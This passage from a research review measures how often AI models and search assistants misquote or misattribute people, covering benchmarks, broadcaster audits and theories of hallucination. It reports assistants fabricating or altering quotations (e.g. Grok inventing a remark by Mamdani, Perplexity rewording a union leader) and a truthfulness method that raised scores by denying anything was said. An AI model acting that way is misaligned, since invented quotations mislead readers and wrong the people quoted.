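| GPT-5.1, direct | 26.7% | 60.3% | 13.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1, indirect | 13.0% | 29.2% | 57.8% | 31% |
| Kimi K2.5, direct | 22.5% | 66.5% | 11.0% | 25% |
| Kimi K2.5, indirect | 16.4% | 49.2% | 34.4% | 25% |

GPT-5.1 left out the author far more often under the indirect prompt, but the names it did give were no more likely to be right. This suggests that it wasn't mainly leaving out the names it was likely to get wrong. Its true accuracy may be a little higher than the table shows, because the scoring software looked for anything resembling an author's name and may have counted other people mentioned in a summary of the quotation's context.

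Kimi K2.5 overtook GPT-5.1 under the indirect prompt because it named somebody more often. Berman and colleagues take the change in ranking as a sign that models can often identify authors they don't mention. In one example that supports this, GPT-5.1 correctly credited a quotation to the novelist Alice Walker when asked for the author, but left her out when asked for the context. However, about half of Kimi's summaries named the wrong person.

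The researchers are concerned about whose names summaries leave out. They don't claim that a summary has to include a name, and leaving one out is not a misattribution.

### Fame, race and gender

In all the models, accuracy rose with the number of Google results for the author, probably because famous people's words appear more often in training data. The relationship was strongest in the best models. The average of 26.7% is therefore a poor guide to how GPT-5.1 handles quotations from Churchill or Einstein. AttriBench has at most ten quotations from any one person, so even if it included both men, they would hardly affect the average.

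The quotations are also little known. Berman and colleagues sampled 3,188 from the race-and-gender set and searched Google for each one's full text together with its author's name. The median quotation returned only about 30 to 36 results, depending on the group. A well-known line from a presidential speech would return many more, and a model would probably do much better on it.

The gaps between groups remained after matching for fame. In the race-and-gender set, every model was most accurate for White men under both prompts. Under the direct prompt, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about 10 percentage points more accurate for White men than for the other three groups. Accuracy was consistently lowest for Black women. In the four-race set, nine of the eleven models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Latino or Asian authors.

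Omissions followed the same pattern. On average across the models, answers to the indirect prompt left out White men 10 points less often than Black men or White women, and 15 points less often than Black women. In the four-race set, the models left out White authors 8 points less often than Black authors and 10 points less often than Latino and Asian authors.

The causes are harder to establish. A Google search for quotations and names found similar numbers for all four groups, which is evidence against the explanation that the web more often prints White men's quotations next to their names. The researchers report that search only for the race-and-gender set, so it can't settle the matter for Latino and Asian authors. Matching authors by fame also doesn't match them by profession or period. If one group contains more novelists from earlier centuries, for example, a model may have been trained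 on their complete works, whereas an athlete's words may survive only in scattered interviews. Most of the race labels came from two language models that had to agree, but a check of 200 authors found only two with a wrong race or gender, so bad labels are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

The choice of speakers in a test can change the overall score by several points. A random sample from JSTET would contain more White men than AttriBench does, and they would be more famous than the White men in AttriBench. The same models would probably score higher on that sample.

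### With the right author in the prompt

In a further experiment, the researchers gave the models the answer by adding five quotations with their authors to each prompt: the quotation in question and the four most similar ones in the dataset. Each had a similarity score, which was always 1.0 for the quotation in question. To save money, they ran GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on only 1,200 quotations.

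Accuracy became almost perfect for all eleven models under the direct prompt, which included the author's name. GPT-5.1 could easily report the author when given the name, so its failures in the main test were failures of memory. However, this is about the easiest form of retrieval possible. A real search may return the wrong page or one that misattributes the quotation.

Models still failed to attribute some quotations correctly when given the indirect prompt. On average across groups, GPT-5.1 didn't name the right author for about 4% of the quotations in the race-and-gender set and 7% in the four-race set. For GPT-OSS-120B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the average was about 21% in the race-and-gender set. Some large gaps between groups also remained. GPT-OSS-120B failed to credit 16% of the quotations by White authors but 32% of those by Latino authors.

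Most of these failures disappeared when the researchers changed the prompt to ask for the context "mentioning the author if relevant". All the models then did almost perfectly when the author was supplied. A developer who wants summaries to credit people can probably get most of this improvement by asking for credit in the prompt.

### When the model supplies the quotation

*QUILL*, from 2024, comes closer to measuring how often models invent quotations. Its researchers chose quotations from seven fields, including law, diplomacy and journalism, and searched the web for articles that used them. They used these articles to make 600 passages in English, modern Chinese and classical Chinese, each with a gap where the model had to supply a fitting quotation.

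Two of the test's five scores measure accuracy. *Authenticity* is the share of quotations that are real, and *credibility* is the share that come from the author or source named in the surrounding text.

| Model | Authenticity | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.60 | 0.11 |
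| Llama 2 13B | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| *QUILL*'s own method | 1.00 | 1.00 |

About 21% of GPT-4o's quotations were not genuine, with a margin of error of roughly 3 points based on 600 contexts. The figure was 52% for Llama 2 13B, an older and much smaller model. These results are compatible with the low scores on AttriBench because here the model selected the quotation and could use familiar ones, and the researchers found that models tend to repeat well-known quotations.

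The credibility scores are much worse, and they matter more to a reader who sees a name next to the quotation. The paper's discussion calls GPT-4o's score of 0.23 the best result, but its table lists 0.39 for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering. Even at that score, about six in ten quotations didn't match the named source.

The credibility scores may be unreliable. An invented quotation can't come from the source named in the text, so every quotation that passes on credibility should also pass on authenticity, and the two scores should be positively correlated. With GPT-4o's averages, the correlation would be about 0.28. *QUILL* reports −0.04, which suggests that some quotations were judged false and then still matched to the named source. The paper instead presents the low figure as evidence that the scores are independent.

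The researchers' own method searches a database of 32,022 quotations, picks the one that best fits the context, and puts it in the prompt with its author or source. Its perfect scores are therefore no evidence of how well models quote from memory. The authenticity check uses the same database, so a model that copies the quotation correctly will pass, even if the database took a misattribution from one of its aggregator sources.

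*QUILL* also tested the effect of reasoning, which was off or minimal in AttriBench. Asking the models to think step by step raised the authenticity of Qwen1.5-72B's quotations from 0.72 to 0.78 but lowered that of Llama 2 13B's from 0.48 to 0.45. Newer models are trained extensively to reason, so these small, mixed effects are a weak guide to how much reasoning would help them.

The task resembles normal use, because people ask chatbots for a good quotation to put in a speech or article. But the models are at least a year and a half old, and the scores combine three languages. GPT-4o's 21% is better treated as a historical figure for one model than as an estimate for a current chatbot answering in English.

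### Sixteen popular misquotations

AttriBench left out most disputed quotations. The older *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) instead contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception, including 16 about misquotations.

The researchers deliberately made the test hard. They tried their first questions on GPT-3, which was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 afterwards, using what they had learned. An answer such as "I have no comment" counted as truthful. Across all 817 questions, the best version of GPT-3 gave truthful answers 58% of the time, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. A person with internet access gave truthful answers 94% of the time.

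Two later papers include older models' answers to the misquotation questions, each labeled true or false. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, got 5 of the 16 right before the researchers applied their method. In *Truth Forest* (2023), its successor Llama 2-Chat got 8. With only 16 questions, a score of 5 is consistent with a true accuracy of about 11% to 59%, so these scores are not enough to conclude that one model was better than the other.

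LLaMA-7B gave the popular versions of three quotations. It credited the line about insanity to Einstein. It had Paul Revere shouting "The British are coming!" during his midnight ride, while the reference answer is "The Regulars are coming out". Asked for Neil Armstrong's exact words on the moon, it gave "one small step for man", without the "a" in the reference answer.

Several of the labels are wrong, however. *Inference-Time Intervention* marks "Luke, I am your father" as true, although the reference answer for Darth Vader's line is "No. I am your father". It marks the Queen's words to her mirror in *Snow White* as false, although the model's answer matches the reference answer exactly. (Three of the 16 questions are about film characters, not public figures.) *Truth Forest* accepts Nelson Mandela as the source of "Our deepest fear is that we are powerful beyond measure", which the reference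 answer credits to the writer Marianne Williamson.

*Truth Forest* describes a method for making models more truthful, which raised the score on these questions from 8 to 14. Some of the new answers were absurd. The model stated that Armstrong "did not say any specific words on the moon" and that Mark Twain never publicly commented on false reports of his death. Both answers counted as truthful, so a model could improve its score by denying that people had said anything.

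By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached 60% on a multiple-choice version of the full test, according to *HalluLens* (2025), a later collection of tests for false output. That figure covers all the categories, not just misquotations. A current model could also score high because its training data included the test questions.

Despite these problems, TruthfulQA adds a caveat to AttriBench's finding that a model is more likely to recognise a genuine, undisputed quotation if its author is famous. Famous people are also credited with lines they never said, and a model trained on thousands of copies of a misattribution is likely to repeat it.

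### Longer passages

In 2025, Adewumi and colleagues reported much higher accuracy with even older models. They split one month's ten most popular books on Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright works, into 400-word passages. They asked Gemma-7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B to name each passage's author, then had people check 162 passages per book. Mixtral did best, with an average accuracy of 0.724.

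Mixtral 8x7B was also tested on AttriBench, where it named the right author less than 10% of the time. The difference must come mostly from the material. A 400-word passage gives the model at least 13 times as much text as any quotation in AttriBench, and it may include characters' names. The passages' authors also wrote some of the most widely read books in the world. A headline such as "AI identifies authors 72% of the time" would be accurate for the test that used these passages but badly wrong for AttriBench.

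Mixtral's results varied widely, even among these ten popular books. On the researchers' error index, where 1 is the worst score, the model did badly on three books and reached 0.87 on one of them. Accuracy was higher for books whose titles appeared more often on Wikipedia, but the number of downloads did not predict accuracy well. Both this study and AttriBench found that models do better with authors or books that people write about more.

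The study is weak evidence about misquotation in normal use, because few people paste 400 words of a classic novel into a chatbot and ask who wrote them. But it suggests that a longer excerpt can help a model identify the speaker, so a user who has more of the text should probably include it.

### Scientists, politicians and current models

As of early December 2026, no published test of how often models misquote people from memory appears to cover the leading models of late 2026, and none appears to be limited to scientists or to politicians. AttriBench includes people from many walks of life but doesn't report results by profession.

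Researchers could fill part of this gap with little effort, using the data and code that Berman and colleagues have released. Wikidata, which they used for some of their labels, had the gender of 70% to 80% of the quoted authors in each group of the race-and-gender set, and its entries usually list occupations too. A researcher could pick out the scientists and politicians and test current models on their quotations, with reasoning on and off. The sample would still favour quotations that somebody thought worth collecting.

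Some studies of politicians measure related abilities rather than how often models misquote. *ParliaBench* (2025) has models write speeches in the style of British members of parliament and scores the language and how authentic the politics seem. It does not check the facts in the speeches against parliamentary records, so a model could score well and still misquote members.

In a study that Forum AI released in May 2026, chatbots wrongly attributed quotations to public figures "hundreds of times", according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. Claude did so most often. In one case, it credited Raúl Grijalva, a congressman from Arizona, with remarks about campaigning that he had not made. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions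 about the news, and that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

Calculating a misquotation rate from "hundreds of times" would require knowing how many quotations the chatbots gave, and Claude may have quoted people more often than the others did. The chatbots may also have searched the web for some answers, in which case some of the errors weren't failures of memory.

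The study is still closer to normal use than AttriBench, because it used ordinary questions about current events and didn't specify when the chatbots should quote somebody. Many consumer products now search before they answer. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that basing answers on retrieved documents has begun to improve accuracy but has not made it perfect. AttriBench's results apply most directly when a model answers from memory, whether search is off or available but unused.

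## How often models misquote when they have sources

A model that searches the web before answering often has the speaker's exact words in its input but can still misquote them. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked four assistants and found significant problems with the quotations in 12% of the answers that included quotations. Gemini had the highest rate, at 20%, and Copilot the lowest, at 4%.

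### The broadcasters' test

These figures come from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the full results of the study that supplied the toolkit's examples of fabricated, altered and misattributed quotations. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. From questions that audiences had searched for, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?", they picked the ones that most of the broadcasters had covered, without considering how hard they were. None of the questions the EBU lists asks for a quotation, but 1,053 of the 2,709 answers (39%) contained one.

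Each prompt began with a request for the broadcaster's own reporting, for example "Use NPR sources where possible." The assistants could still use other sources, and the journalists didn't mark them down for it. Many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI assistants from reading their websites but lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants had better access to reliable articles than usual. The testers used the free versions with default settings because most people probably use the assistants that way. ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI and Google have since released much newer models.

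The 271 journalists who judged the answers didn't know which assistant had written them. They compared the direct quotations with the cited sources and checked that the answer credited the right person. They then chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". A problem was significant if it materially affected the quality they were judging. Under the instructions, a significant factual error was one that could materially mislead the reader. A slightly reworded quotation that kept its meaning would therefore probably count as "some issues".

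| Assistant | Answers with a direct quotation | Significant issues | Some issues | No issues | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 262 | 28 (11%) | 65 (25%) | 158 (60%) | 11 (4%) |
| Copilot | 190 | 8 (4%) | 43 (23%) | 134 (71%) | 5 (3%) |
| Gemini | 290 | 59 (20%) | 103 (36%) | 99 (34%) | 29 (10%) |
| Perplexity | 311 | 33 (11%) | 80 (26%) | 192 (62%) | 6 (2%) |
| All four | 1,053 | 128 (12%) | 291 (28%) | 583 (55%) | 51 (5%) |

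Including the "some issues" answers raises the error rate from 12% to 40%. The higher rate is probably closer to what a word-for-word comparison would find, but journalists may also have used "some issues" for small faults other than altered wording, such as a vague citation.

Both percentages are shares of answers, and some answers contained several quotations, so the error rate per quotation is probably lower. About 5% of all 2,709 answers, including those with no quotations, contained significant misquotation. The figure was 9% for Gemini and 1% for Copilot, partly because Copilot quoted people less often, with a direct quotation in 28% of its answers compared with 46% for Perplexity.

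If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points for Gemini's 20% and about 3 for Copilot's 4%. The true margins are wider because the same 30 questions were asked in every language. Even so, the gap between Gemini and Copilot is too large to be due to chance, while ChatGPT and Perplexity are level with each other.

Gemini's rate may partly reflect bad citations. The journalists checked quotations against the cited sources, but 42% of all Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. Gemini often attributed its information to the broadcaster named in the prompt, then linked to a different outlet or to nothing. The EBU suggests this may have happened because the prompt asked for the broadcaster's sources. A genuine quotation with the wrong link could have failed the check. Quotations with no link were hard to judge, which would explain why journalists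 chose "don't know" more often for Gemini.

The quality checks could also have affected the rate. Project teams at each broadcaster reviewed every problem that a journalist had marked as significant, to make sure the evidence supported it. This would have removed false alarms but seldom caught misquotations the journalist had missed. The journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, so they probably missed some.

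The broadcasters didn't repeat their questions with search turned off, so their results don't show how much search helped. Comparing the 12% with GPT-5.1's results on AttriBench, where it named the wrong person for about 60% of quotations, doesn't show this either, because the AttriBench testers chose obscure quotations, whereas the assistants chose their own from the news.

### The BBC's earlier figure

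The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024 and published the results the following February. Tobitt (2025), in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*, reports that the BBC found eight quotations from its articles that the assistants had altered or that did not appear on the cited page. All the assistants except ChatGPT made this error. The BBC put the error rate at 13%, but this figure measures something different from the later 12%.

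The earlier study's 13% covers any alteration, while the later study's 12% covers only significant problems. Counting every problem would raise the later figure to as much as 40%. The earlier figure is also limited to quotations from BBC articles, while the later one includes any source.

It is also unclear whether the 13% is a share of answers or of quotations. According to Tobitt, 62 answers cited BBC quotations, and 8 divided by 62 is 13%. But Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, quotes the BBC as saying that "13% of the quotes" were altered or missing. If some of the 62 answers contained several quotations, the share of quotations with an error was below 13%. With so few cases, the result is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 23%.

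The BBC also tested different versions of the products, using paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second. The EBU still compares the BBC's results from the two rounds, using 362 answers from the first and 237 from the second. The share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The comparison has no separate figure for quotations, so it doesn't show whether the assistants had become better at quoting.

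### Can search tools find the source of an excerpt?

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, tested an earlier step, identifying the source of a text. Its researchers gave search tools excerpts from news articles and asked where each one came from. They chose only excerpts for which an ordinary search engine returned the article among its first three results.

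In the first test, from the Tow Center's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), researchers gave ChatGPT 200 excerpts, ten from each of 20 publishers, and checked whether it correctly identified the publisher, date and web address. ChatGPT got at least one of these wrong in 153 cases and acknowledged that it couldn't answer accurately in only seven. Blocking can't explain most of the failures, because only 40 excerpts came from publishers that blocked ChatGPT's search software. At least 113 failures were among the 160 excerpts from publishers that allowed access.

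Asking ChatGPT the same question again could change its answer. The researchers asked it twice about an excerpt from the Washington Post. It first credited the New York Times and gave the wrong date, then got everything right and provided a working link.

OpenAI objected that this was "an atypical test of our product". Few people do paste in a paragraph and ask for its web address. But the task is easy for a search engine, and a tool that can't find a passage from its exact wording may also do poorly when a user asks only what a minister said last week.

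The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, extended the test to eight tools and 1,600 queries. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. The paid versions, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more right answers than the cheaper versions but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often. Copilot declined more queries than it answered, even though none of the publishers had blocked it.

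Many of the errors were in the link a tool gave rather than the article it named. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, sometimes after it had identified the article correctly. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. The researchers asked each tool each question only once and warn that the same prompts would probably produce different answers on another day.

The Tow Center's percentages are best used as evidence of how often these tools failed to find or cite the right document, not as misquotation rates. A tool can fail to find the right article and still name the right speaker, or vice versa. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies of three Texas Tribune articles, which deprives the Tribune of credit and readers, but a syndicated copy normally has the same quotations under the same names. ChatGPT cited the correct article about Ukraine's minerals deal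 but attributed the economy minister's words to Zelensky. Many news excerpts are also the reporter's own prose and have no quoted speaker.

### Audits from 2026

Newer audits provide little additional information about quotations. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its 2026 benchmark, describes how fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes attribution, and the fact-checkers found that models were inconsistent in how clearly they attributed claims to sources. None of the five scores measures quotations separately, so the benchmark can't provide a misquotation rate.

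Full Fact did find a false quotation in a separate trial. Starting in February 2026, its reporters asked several models about claims they were about to fact-check, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. One question was whether Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the country. Grok correctly answered that he hadn't, but falsely added that Mamdani had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped the quotation but denied that Mamdani was the mayor of New York.

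In another case, Gemini 2.5 Flash credited York's city council with statements about flag displays that the council had never published, including the phrase "racist, exclusionary and rooted in imperialist history". Most of the 39 errors concerned images and videos. Full Fact doesn't report how many quotations the models gave, so these two cases show only that such errors still occurred in 2026.

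Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a much larger audit, in which about 30% of chatbots' answers contained at least one factual error. That single figure covers wrong attributions as well as wrong dates, numbers and policy details. Forum AI used AI judges to score the answers, after adjusting the judges until they agreed with human experts 86% of the time. Judges with that level of overall agreement could still be poor at detecting misquotations.

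The broadcasters' figures from mid-2025 therefore still seem to be the best published rates for quotations in sourced answers. The EBU doesn't appear to have published a second international round as of early December 2026. The EBU's questions were mostly about politics, so there is even less evidence on how well assistants quote scientists from sources.

### Where a sourced quotation goes wrong

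A sourced quotation can fail in four ways:

1. The search finds the wrong document.
2. The document itself misquotes the speaker.
3. The model changes the words.
4. The model credits the words to another person in the document.

ChatGPT credited an excerpt from a reader's letter in the Orlando Sentinel to a Time magazine article about Donald Trump's election win. The Tow Center found incorrect citations like this in more than a third of ChatGPT's answers. But citing the wrong document doesn't always lead to a wrong quotation. When the Tow Center asked about a New York Times article on an endangered whale, ChatGPT cited a site that had plagiarised the whole article, so anyone quoted in the original would have been quoted in the copy too.

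A document can also be wrong because it is old. When the BBC asked whether people should worry about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was "underway in Oxford", citing a BBC article from 2006. An assistant that quotes a politician from an article that old may get every word right and still mislead the reader about the politician's current position.

A model can misquote someone by accurately copying a source that contains a false quotation. Six chatbots credited Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, with the "flock of sheep" remark, which came from a fake news report. Reliable outlets can cause the same error. The false quotation attributed to Pierre Poilievre remained in the New York Times article for more than two weeks, and any assistant that copied it accurately during that time would have misquoted him.

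In the broadcasters' test, journalists compared quotations with the cited source and not with the primary record, so the test's 12% figure leaves out misquotations that an assistant copied faithfully from a published article.

ChatGPT's "stupid trade war" quotation counts as a change of wording because the news reports behind it were accurate.

*Changed words.* The BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes", the answer quoted Sharon Graham, leader of the Unite union, as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". The BBC article quoted her as saying that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" of that size "with no mitigation". Only seven of the 14 words in Perplexity's version match hers in order. Perplexity's wording is milder and more formal. It also changes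 her complaint, because an employer can mitigate a pay cut without paying compensation, for example by phasing it in.

Another alteration changed the meaning of a statement by the European Parliament. In an article by the German broadcaster ZDF, the Parliament stated that the criteria for joining the European Union "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity changed the end of the quotation to say that the criteria "remain unmet". The Parliament was refusing to bargain with Turkey, but the altered quotation states that Turkey has failed to meet the criteria. Perplexity also didn't name the speaker, so a reader couldn't easily have looked up the statement.

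Assistants also attribute statements to the wrong person or organization. Besides the Zelensky case, the EBU describes Gemini crediting the Belgian broadcaster VRT with the view that the AI revolution wouldn't have happened without the chipmaker Nvidia. VRT was quoting Tom Simonts, a financial economist. This error is easy to make with news articles because they name both an outlet and several speakers. Crediting the outlet with a speaker's opinion also makes the outlet look partisan.

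Models sometimes leave out the speaker altogether. Copilot told the Czech public radio broadcaster, as fact, that NATO membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". Its source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. The error began with the same failure to keep track of who was talking as a misattributed quotation, but it doesn't count as one under the definitions used here, because Copilot neither used quotation marks nor named anyone else.

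AttriBench reports near-perfect results when the prompt contained the right author. Those results are a poor guide to how often assistants confuse speakers in news reports, where the speaker's name may be several sentences away from the quotation, with other people's names in between.

### Telling the failures apart

A tester who saves every page that the assistant retrieved can usually work out what happened:

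| Where the quoted words turn up | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| On the cited page, but the primary record differs | The page misquotes the speaker |
| On the cited page, under someone else's name | The model credited the wrong person |
| On the cited page, in similar but different wording | The model changed the words |
| On another page that the search returned | The model cited the wrong page |
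| On none of the pages | The search missed the right document, or the model invented the words |

Testers can rarely do this with consumer apps, which may show only the pages the assistant chose to cite. Perplexity's answer about the Birmingham strike contained two more quotations, one from the Unite union and one from a council spokesperson. Neither was in the cited articles, and the evaluators couldn't find them elsewhere. That is good evidence that the quotations were fabricated, but testers can't tell from it whether Perplexity loosely rewrote a page it didn't cite or had no relevant page. Grok's false quotation from Mamdani is even harder to classify, because Full Fact doesn't report what sources, if any, Grok used.

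The EBU labels its examples as fabricated, altered or misattributed, but it doesn't count how many of the 128 answers with significant problems fall into each group. In 87 of the 128, including 28 of Perplexity's 33, at least one of the bad quotations came with a citation of the evaluating broadcaster's own content. The assistants had often found, or at least named, the outlet that the prompt asked for, which suggests that many of the errors arose after the search. This evidence is weaker for Gemini (39 of 59), because it often named a broadcaster without linking to any of its articles.

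## Why models invent or misassign quotations

When a model misquotes somebody from memory, the most likely reason is that the words were rare in its training data or often appeared there under the wrong name. Researchers have good evidence for both effects, but nearly all of it concerns facts other than quotations. Other proposed causes help explain which wrong name or wording the model produces, and why it answers at all. The least supported explanation is that broken transcripts separate words from their speakers, which nobody seems to have tested.

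### Quotations that appear once

Some facts, such as the answers to arithmetic problems, follow from a rule, so a model can get them right without having seen them. Others are arbitrary, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a model which predicts text well must get a certain share of arbitrary facts wrong. The exact wording of a remark is arbitrary, because a reader who knows a minister's policy still can't work out which sentence she used to defend it. Who said a given sentence is less arbitrary, because its style and subject narrow down the likely speakers.

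The proof builds on an estimate that Alan Turing devised. Count the items in a sample that appear exactly once. Their share of the sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be one the sample doesn't contain. For quotations, the argument goes like this:

1. If 20% of the mentions of quotations in the training data are of quotations mentioned only once, about 20% of future mentions will be of quotations the model has never seen.
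2. A model that predicts text well has to allow for them, so it gives unseen quotations a total probability of about 20%.
3. It can't tell the real unseen quotations from false ones, and there are vastly more plausible false ones. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to quotations that nobody said.

The second step assumes that the model is calibrated in the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text, not in the confidence it states in an answer. The argument does not require errors in the training data.

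Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to cover questions and answers of "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $s$ is the share of them whose question appears exactly once, $E$ is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. Suppose the training data contain 10 million mentions of quotations:

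| Times each quotation appears | Quotations | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 3,000,000 |

Two-thirds of the quotations appear only once, but they make up 20% of the mentions, so $s$, which is the share of mentions, is 20%. The term with the logarithm is 4.2 percentage points, and $2/E$ is close to zero because there are so many ways to get a quotation wrong. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore misquote at least 15.8% of the time on questions that follow the same pattern as the training data. With only 10,000 mentions, the term with the logarithm would be 90 points, so the bound is useful only for large collections.

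This theory allows for a model that has memorized every quotation in its training data, even those that appear only once. The errors come from quotations missing from the data, and the theory uses the number that appear once only to estimate how many are missing. Real models also get quotations from their training data wrong, which can push the error rate above the bound.

A model can also do better than the bound by being miscalibrated, for example by abstaining whenever it isn't sure. Both papers stress that false output is therefore not inevitable. The bound applies best to a model that has only been trained to predict text, because the later training that turns it into an assistant tends to make it less calibrated.

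Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on very simple models that generate each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The false share stayed below 100% because miscalibration also rose, as the formula allows. Miao and Kearns also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut false statements by up to 40%. Developers usually do the opposite and remove duplicates. If the result carries over to quotations, repeating verified ones during training should reduce misquotation, but nobody seems to have tried it.

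The theory explains much less about errors in quotations that appear several times. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason why a model should get such facts wrong. Their example is references to books and articles, yet models still invent these. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes two of their conclusions: some errors are unavoidable if the unseen share is large enough, and the error rate is then about equal to that share. For famous lines from presidential speeches, the unseen share is tiny, so the predicted error rate is close to zero.

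Real models seem to need to see a text many times before they can recall it accurately. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 list 100 computer science papers from memory. Only 15 references were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Accuracy rose with a paper's citation count, which Niimi used as a rough measure of how often the paper appears in training data. The model began to switch from guessing to recall at around 90 citations, and reproduced references almost verbatim from about 1,250. These thresholds are uncertain because the sample is small and covers one field. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) supports the general pattern with evidence from several languages that the model was more likely to recall facts that appeared more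 often in its training data.

Niimi also found that the model got titles and first authors right at fairly low citation counts, but co-authors and journals only at about 1,000 citations. The year was no more accurate for famous papers than for obscure ones. Models may likewise recall some parts of a quotation better than others, because people often repeat the striking half of a sentence and seldom repeat the rest, or the date. A model trained on those repetitions would reproduce the famous phrase and make up the words around it, and graders would label the result an altered quotation.

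### One false name, repeated 900 times

Suppose that quotation aggregators in the training data credit a sentence to Einstein 900 times, and 30 other pages credit it to the person who really said it. A model that learned only these frequencies would give Einstein a probability of $900/930$, or 97%. At a temperature of zero, it would always name Einstein. At 0.7, the temperature used in AttriBench, the 30-to-1 ratio becomes about 129 to 1 ($30^{1/0.7}$), so the model would name Einstein 99% of the time and the real speaker only about 1%, despite the 30 correct attributions in the training data.

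The calculation leaves out the wording of the question. Suppose 25 of the 30 corrections contain the phrase "really said", but only 5 of the 900 aggregator pages do. If a user asks who really said the sentence, the relevant frequencies are closer to 25 and 5, and the right name has a probability of about 83%. Testers could ask the question with and without "really" to find out whether a model has learned the correction but rarely gives it.

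Removing duplicates would also change the result. Aggregators copy one another, so 900 pages might shrink to 60 distinct ones, while most corrections would remain because different people wrote them. Einstein's share would then fall to 67%, but a model at temperature zero would still name him every time.

Quotations misattributed to one very famous person should cause more errors than quotations misattributed to many different people. If 900 false credits all name one person and 30 credits name the right speaker, the wrong person would be the most likely answer. If the same 900 false credits were spread evenly over 45 people, each would have 20, and the right speaker would be the most likely single answer.

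Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found the same difference in a controlled experiment. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions contained random mistakes, the largest model in the main experiment assigned 59% of the probability to correct solutions, compared with the 50% expected if it had only copied their frequency in the training data. When one false rule produced all the wrong solutions, this advantage disappeared. When the false rule was also more common, the models favored the false solutions. In a related set-up, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training examples were false, and in 90% when 80% were false.

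Most of the experiment concerned mathematics, but Krestnikov also replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed list, so that every "France" became "Japan". The models didn't prefer the original paragraphs to these consistently altered ones. Wrongly crediting one sentence to Einstein on hundreds of pages is a similarly consistent error. However, Krestnikov's models were far smaller than commercial models, and he makes no claims about the commercial ones.

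The evidence for commercial models is indirect. LLaMA-7B, the small Meta model tested on TruthfulQA's misquotation questions, credited the insanity line to Einstein, as expected if models copy misquotations from their training data. But one answer can't establish where an error came from. Later training also removes some common misconceptions, according to Kalai and colleagues, so an assistant may correct a famous misquotation that the same model would have repeated before that training.

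Counting the false credits and corrections in real training data would help. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) did this for disputed medical claims in Dolma, the public text collection that Berman and colleagues used to check their measure of fame. An estimated 31% of the relevant documents supported a link between vaccines and autism, and 61% supported a link between fluoride and cancer. No comparable count of misattributed quotations seems to exist, so the 900 and 30 in this example are illustrative.

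### Transcripts that lose their speakers

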